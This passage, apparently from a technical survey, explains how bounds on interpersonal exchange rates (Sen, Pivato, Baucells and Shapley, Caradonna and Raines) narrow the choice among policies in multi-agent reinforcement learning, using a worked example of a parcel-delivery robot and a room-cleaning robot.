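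A simpler approach is to choose which group to prioritize. In *Smart Transportation Without Neurons* (2026), Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos plan metro lines for the same two cities, and one of their reward functions counts only the demand met in the neighborhoods with the lowest house prices. This avoids comparing gains between groups, but it ignores everyone else and relies on house prices to identify who is worst off. Another reward function weights groups by how well served they were before the new line. The Lorenz experiments instead count the demand that the new line meets, so a group with good existing connections can appear badly off because the new line bypasses it.

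## Partial comparability: bounds on the exchange rate between agents

A transport planner can rank some lines without deciding whether groups or travelers should count equally. In the example where the cheap neighborhoods generate a fifth as many trips as the expensive ones, a percentage point for the cheap ones is worth a full point for the expensive ones if groups count equally, and a fifth of a point if travelers do. A line that gives the cheap neighborhoods six points more than another line does, and the expensive ones one point less, is better either way. If it gives the cheap ones only three points more, it is better only if groups count equally, so the planner leaves the two lines unranked.

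Most people would deny that Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, though nobody knows the exchange rate between Nero's welfare and theirs. Pivato (2010) recalls this example of Sen's in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) developed a formal theory of such judgments, which need some comparison between people but not an exact one.

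### A range instead of a single rate

Let *w* be the worth of one clean room in parcels, so that a policy's sum is A + *w*B. The designer sets a lowest and a highest value for *w*, and ranks one policy above another only if its sum is larger for every *w* in that range. The difference between two policies' sums is linear in *w*, so the designer only needs to check the two ends of the range.

| Policy | Sum at *w* = 0.5 | Sum at *w* = 1.1 | Sum at *w* = 2 |
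|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (10,0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| P2 (9,4) | **11** | **13.4** | 17 |
| P3 (6,6) | 9 | 12.6 | 18 |
| P4 (3,9) | 7.5 | 12.9 | **21** |
| P5 (0,10) | 5 | 11 | 20 |
| P6 (5,5) | 7.5 | 10.5 | 15 |

If the exchange rate is between 0.5 and 2, P2 has a larger sum than P1 at both bounds, P4 than P5, and P3 than P6. P2, P3 and P4 remain because their order at one bound is the reverse of their order at the other. If the upper bound is lowered to 1.1, P2 has the largest sum at both bounds and is the only policy left.

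If the designer sets no bounds, *w* can be any positive number and the rule becomes Pareto dominance. A policy that gives A less than another policy does has the smaller sum when *w* is close enough to zero, and a policy that gives B less has the smaller sum when *w* is large enough. So a policy has the larger sum at every rate only if it is at least as good for both robots and better for one. If the bounds allow only one rate, the rule compares policies by the ordinary weighted sum.

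Pivato (2009) reports in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Sen constructed a family of rankings between these extremes, numbered from 0 for Pareto dominance to 1 for the sum. Higher-numbered rankings allow fewer exchange rates, so they keep every verdict of the lower-numbered ones and can add new ones. In a simple version for the robots, the ranking numbered α allows every rate from α to 1/α.

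| α | Admissible rates | Policies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All positive rates | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 3.33 | P2, P3, P4, P5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | P2, P3, P4 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 to 1.33 | P2, P4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.11 | P2 |
| 1 | 1 only | P2 |

The position of the range can matter more than its width. The range from 0.75 to 1.33 is proportionally narrower than the one from 0.5 to 1.1, but it leaves two policies instead of one because it includes 1.2, the rate at which the policy with the largest sum changes from P2 to P4. Perny and colleagues' chain of decisions is an extreme case because the two agents' returns always add up to 7. All eight return vectors remain if a unit for B is worth between 0.99 and 1.01 units for A, but only (7,0) remains if it is worth between 0.5 and 0.99.

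Sen's rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives as long as the bounds do not depend on the menu. Adding the policy (−10,10), which made range and variance normalization switch from P2 to P4, does not change how P2 and P4 compare under Sen's rule. The tradeoff is that its ranking may be incomplete. The rule does not require level comparisons, because adding a constant to one robot's returns changes every policy's sum by the same amount.

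### Why P3 can remain without being best at any rate

P2 has a larger sum than P3 when *w* is below 1.5, and P4 has a larger sum than P3 when *w* is above 1, so at least one of them beats P3 at every rate. But Sen's rule compares two policies at a time, and neither beats P3 over the whole range from 0.5 to 2, so P3 remains. The same is true for any range that extends below 1 and above 1.5.

A designer could instead keep only the policies that are best at some rate in the range, which would leave P2 and P4. This makes sense if a true rate exists and the designer wants the largest sum, since P3 does not have the largest sum at any rate in the range. If no true rate exists, the case against P3 is weaker. The designer then uses the different rates only to test whether a ranking is robust, and no single alternative beats P3 at every rate.

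The two rules agree if the controller may randomize, because a fair coin toss between P2 and P4 beats P3 at every rate. Pivato shows that, when the available returns form a convex shape, a point on the front remains if the slope there is within the bounds. For the robots, the front's three straight stretches correspond to rates of 0.25, 1.2 and 3, so bounds of 0.5 and 2 keep the whole stretch from P2 to P4 and remove the rest. At a corner, many lines touch the front without crossing it, and Pivato requires in a footnote that all of their slopes lie within the bounds. This seems to be a slip, because one slope within the bounds is enough. The corner P2 is best at every rate from 0.5 to 1.1, although some of the lines that touch it have slopes outside the bounds.

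### How much comparison a choice requires

Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, characterizes the least comparison needed to rank two given outcomes. For the robots, this means finding the exchange rate at which two policies tie. The designer can rank P2 above P1 by judging only that four clean rooms are worth more than one parcel, and P4 above P5 by judging only that one room is worth less than three parcels. These two crude judgments reduce the front to P2, P3 and P4. Choosing between P2 and P4 is harder, because the designer must know whether a room is worth more than 1.2 parcels.

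Blackorby also lets each person's importance vary with the pair of outcomes being ranked, so that people count for more when they feel more strongly about the pair, relative to some norm. Robot A would count for more in ranking P2 against P3, where it stands to lose three parcels, than in ranking P1 against P2, where it stands to lose one. The result is a nested series of partial rankings that reflects strength of preference. But somebody has to choose each agent's norm, and deciding that two agents' norms correspond means comparing the agents, much like deciding that their ranges correspond.

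### Bounds from agreements within subgroups

With more than two agents, the bounds for different pairs must be consistent with each other. *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008) studies groups in which every subgroup has its own, possibly incomplete, ranking of lotteries. It assumes the extended Pareto rule, under which, if two disjoint subgroups both prefer one option to another, their union does too. The theory gives a lower and an upper bound on the exchange rate for each pair of agents.

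Suppose that a third robot, C, waters plants, and that the robots' owners have reached three agreements.

| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A and B | A room is worth 0.5 to 2 parcels |
| B and C | A plant is worth 0.5 to 2 rooms |
| A and C | A plant is worth 3 to 4 parcels |

A ranking for all three agents must respect every agreement. Since a plant is worth at least three parcels but at most two rooms, a room must be worth at least 1.5 parcels. This narrows the value of a room to between 1.5 and 2 parcels. If C waters the same number of plants under all six policies, only P4 remains, whereas the agreement between A and B alone left the choice among P2, P3 and P4 undecided.

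The agreements can also contradict each other. If the owners of A and C had valued a plant at five parcels, no set of rates would satisfy everyone, because the other two agreements allow at most four. Baucells and Shapley call the consistency requirement "no arbitrage", by analogy with currency markets, where a trader can profit from inconsistent exchange rates.

Exact agreements are more powerful. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but nine exact rates are enough to give the whole group a complete ranking if they connect everyone. The ranking is given by a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but here its completeness is a result rather than an initial assumption. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, extend this to agreements within larger subgroups that overlap. Among seven people, complete rankings for the subgroups {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {3,5,6} and {4,7}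 are enough to produce one for all seven.

The theorem requires each person to have a pair of options that matters to nobody else. In one case without this condition, the groups {1,2} and {2,3,4} both have complete rankings, but the four people together do not.

A chain of agreements has two practical weaknesses. Agents at opposite ends may have to accept a rate they never discussed and would both reject. The bounds also multiply along the chain, so uncertainty grows with each link. If every link has bounds of 0.5 and 2, three links give bounds of 0.125 and 8, and the highest possible rate is 64 times the lowest.

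### Pivato's approximate comparisons

Pivato's 2009 paper starts with an incomplete ranking of people's situations. The ranking might place someone who is safe and healthy above someone in a concentration camp, but leave two people in similar circumstances unranked. The missing comparisons may be unknown or meaningless. Pivato compares the unknown ones to errors in timing distant events, and the meaningless ones to special relativity, in which some pairs of events have no order in time.

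Pivato shows that "even very weak assumptions about interpersonal comparability" can be enough to narrow the choice to fairly small parts of the Pareto front. In one example, two people's utilities have the same unit, but their zero points may differ by up to δ. An approximate version of maximin then keeps only the points on the front where the two returns differ by at most δ. If the robots can randomize and δ is 1, these points form the short stretch from (6.8, 5.8) to (5.7, 6.7). If δ is at most 2, P3 is the only one of the six fixed policies that remains.

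For the robots, this is a strong assumption because it requires a parcel and a room to count equally. The result is more useful where a common unit already exists and only the starting levels are uncertain. If the unit itself is uncertain, as with bounds of 0.5 and 2, much more of the front remains.

The approximate utilitarian ranking places one option above another if its total utility is larger under every admissible way of measuring utility. Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proves that any ranking must agree with it wherever it ranks one option above another, provided that ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, ignores people's identities and treats lotteries consistently. A designer who accepts these conditions can therefore act on the approximate utilitarian ranking without deciding how to rank the remaining pairs. The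 theorem does not apply to maximin, which violates the condition on lotteries. With bounds of 0.5 and 1.1, the approximate utilitarian ranking places P2 above P3, while maximin applied to the original returns places P3 above P2.

### When a common unit exists

Bounds on an exchange rate presuppose that adding gains makes sense in at least one unit. Caradonna and Raines give conditions for this. Their common unit is a family of changes φₜ, where φₜ(*x*) stands for outcome *x* plus *t* units of an abstract good. Utilities are comparable if the same change raises every agent's utility by *t*, whatever the starting outcome:

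*uᵢ*(φₜ(*x*)) = *uᵢ*(*x*) + *t*

For the robots, one unit could be an extra parcel together with 1/*w* extra rooms. This raises both A and *w*B by 1.

They prove that a designer must then maximize the plain sum of the comparable utilities if the ranking meets four conditions: it may use differences in utility but not levels, and it must satisfy independence, a strong Pareto condition and equal treatment of agents. Earlier theorems reached the same conclusion by assuming unit comparison, which the common unit justifies here.

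Caradonna and Raines also give a test for comparability that uses each utility's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Under a mild regularity condition, the utilities are comparable exactly when no combination of their gradients, with coefficients that add up to 1, equals zero. Two agents with directly opposed interests fail the test because their gradients cancel, and rescaling can't help because no change benefits both. Two agents with identical preferences also fail if one agent's utilities are twice the other's, but they pass once the larger utilities are halved.

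If the robots can randomize, they pass the test for every positive *w* because their gradients point in different directions. The test therefore confirms that a common unit exists but does not bound the exchange rate.

Adding agents makes the theory more restrictive. Suppose a third agent gets one point for each parcel and one for each room. If a parcel and a room are worth the same, the common unit consists of one of each. That unit gives the third agent two points, so each of its points must count half. Caradonna and Raines prove that if preferences are sufficiently varied, only a limited number of choices remain open, however many agents are added.

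When several units pass the test, a designer can use them all by applying Sen's rule. A room was worth two-thirds of a parcel under one of the coin tosses that served as common units for the robots, and 1.6 parcels under the other. A designer who finds both units reasonable can treat these values as bounds, which leaves P2, P3 and P4.

### Restricting the weights in reinforcement learning

A MORL program can apply Sen's rule by changing the rewards before training. With bounds of 0.5 and 2, the designer replaces the two robots' rewards with A + 0.5B and A + 2B. Apart from ties at the ends of the range, one policy Pareto-dominates another in the new rewards exactly when it has the larger sum at every admissible rate. Pareto Q-learning and IPRO can then run without modification, and the front they look for contains three policies (P2, P3 and P4) instead of five.

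With three or more agents, the program needs one new reward for each corner of the region of admissible weights. For three agents, bounds on all three pairs can produce up to six corners, so training may involve more objectives even though fewer policies remain.

Algorithms that learn from weighted sums can train on only the admissible weights. For the robots, bounds of 0.5 and 2 reduce the convex coverage set from four policies to P2 and P4.

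*Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) tested a similar restriction in planning, where the program is given the probabilities in advance. An influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance events and their effects on utility. The user states a few preferences between return vectors, and the program infers others from them. For example, someone who prefers (9,4) to (10,0) would give up one parcel for four more rooms, and so should also prefer (5,6) to (6,2).

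In the experiments, even a few such statements greatly reduced the number of undominated return vectors. But the program applies the user's statements only at the end of the calculation. Until then it removes only Pareto-dominated vectors, so it still has to handle the larger set.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives another reason to restrict the weights. A program that learns rewards from people's preferences may get them slightly wrong. Suppose it learns A − 0.2B for the first robot and B − 0.2A for the second. With a weight of *w* on the second reward, the sum is (1 − 0.2*w*)A + (*w* − 0.2)B. If *w* is above 5, the program is rewarded for delivering fewer parcels, and if *w* is below 0.2, for cleaning fewer rooms. Keeping *w* between 0.5 and 2 prevents both. The paper proves that, for a small enough set of weights, the selected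 policies are also Pareto optimal for the true rewards. For larger sets, with three objectives, it proves only approximate Pareto optimality.

### Where the bounds come from

Bounds have to compare parcels and rooms rather than points. Suppose a designer decides that one of B's points is worth 0.5 to 2 of A's, and B's programmer then awards three points per room. A room is now worth 1.5 to 6 parcels, so P4 and P5 remain instead of P2, P3 and P4. Rewards inferred from behavior have no fixed scale, so a bound on them is meaningless until someone connects the numbers to real outcomes.

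One way to make this connection is to judge whether one change improves a person's welfare more than another change improves someone else's. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, builds a theory on such judgments. Each one made about the robots sets a bound on *w*. In a 2010 paper on well-being, Pivato argues that people can already make these judgments to some extent, because they compare their present and future selves when they choose an education or a course of therapy. Robots have no equivalent, so the judgments have to come from the people they serve, perhaps from prices or past decisions.

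Those people may disagree. In another of Pivato's examples, each member of a jury makes their own comparisons, and the group keeps only the ones that everybody accepts. If five jurors value a room at between 0.6 and 1.1 parcels, the robots' jury selects P2. If a sixth juror values it at four parcels, the jury can no longer rule out P3, P4 and P5. Pivato warns that accepting comparisons by a two-thirds majority can create cycles. Cycles cannot occur with only two robots, because the jurors differ in a single number, the exchange rate. The majority rule then amounts to ignoring roughly the lowest and highest thirds of the rates.

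Whoever sets the bounds also has considerable power over the outcome. Lowering the upper bound from 2 to 1.1 guarantees A nine parcels, and A's owner never loses by arguing for lower rates. Setting the bounds before anyone knows which policies are available doesn't remove this incentive, since a lower *w* favors A whatever the policies are.

The bounds can also be more precise than the judgments behind them. With a lower bound of 0.5, P3 remains if the upper bound is 1.51 but not if it is 1.49, and few people could defend that difference. The case against P1 is much stronger, because it holds for any lower bound above 0.25. Reporting the exchange rate at which each policy drops out would show readers which eliminations depend on a fine judgment.

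### When several policies remain

One more question may be enough to settle the choice. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) describes methods that ask an expert for preferences to guide the search or to estimate missing parameters. With bounds of 0.5 and 2, it is useful to ask whether a room is worth more than 1.2 parcels. If it is, only P4 remains; otherwise, only P2 does.

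If nobody can answer, choosing the middle of the range is not a neutral solution, because the result depends on whose units the designer uses. The midpoint between 0.5 and 2 parcels per room is 1.25, which selects P4. In rooms per parcel, the same bounds are again 0.5 and 2, and the midpoint is again 1.25, but this makes a room worth 0.8 parcels and selects P2.

Minimizing the largest possible shortfall from the best sum has the same problem. Measured in parcels, the largest shortfall is 4 for P2, 3 for P3 and 3.5 for P4, so the designer would choose P3. Measured in rooms, the largest shortfalls are 2, 4 and 7, so the designer would choose P2.

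A default outcome can settle the choice without narrowing the range, as P6 does by leaving only P3 when the robots cannot randomize.

More precise exchange rates do not always produce a complete ranking, because some people may be unable to rank the options even for themselves. Danan proves in *Partial utilitarianism* that the group's preferences then cannot satisfy all the axioms of expected utility if the rule for combining preferences must satisfy the Pareto condition and independence.

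A system that chooses repeatedly from an incomplete ranking can end up with a worse policy than it started with. With bounds of 0.5 and 2, P3 is unranked against both P1 and P2, but P2 is better than P1 at every admissible rate. A controller that accepts any unranked switch could therefore move from P2 to P3 and then to P1. It can avoid this by first eliminating every policy that is worse than another at every admissible rate and then switching only among those that remain.
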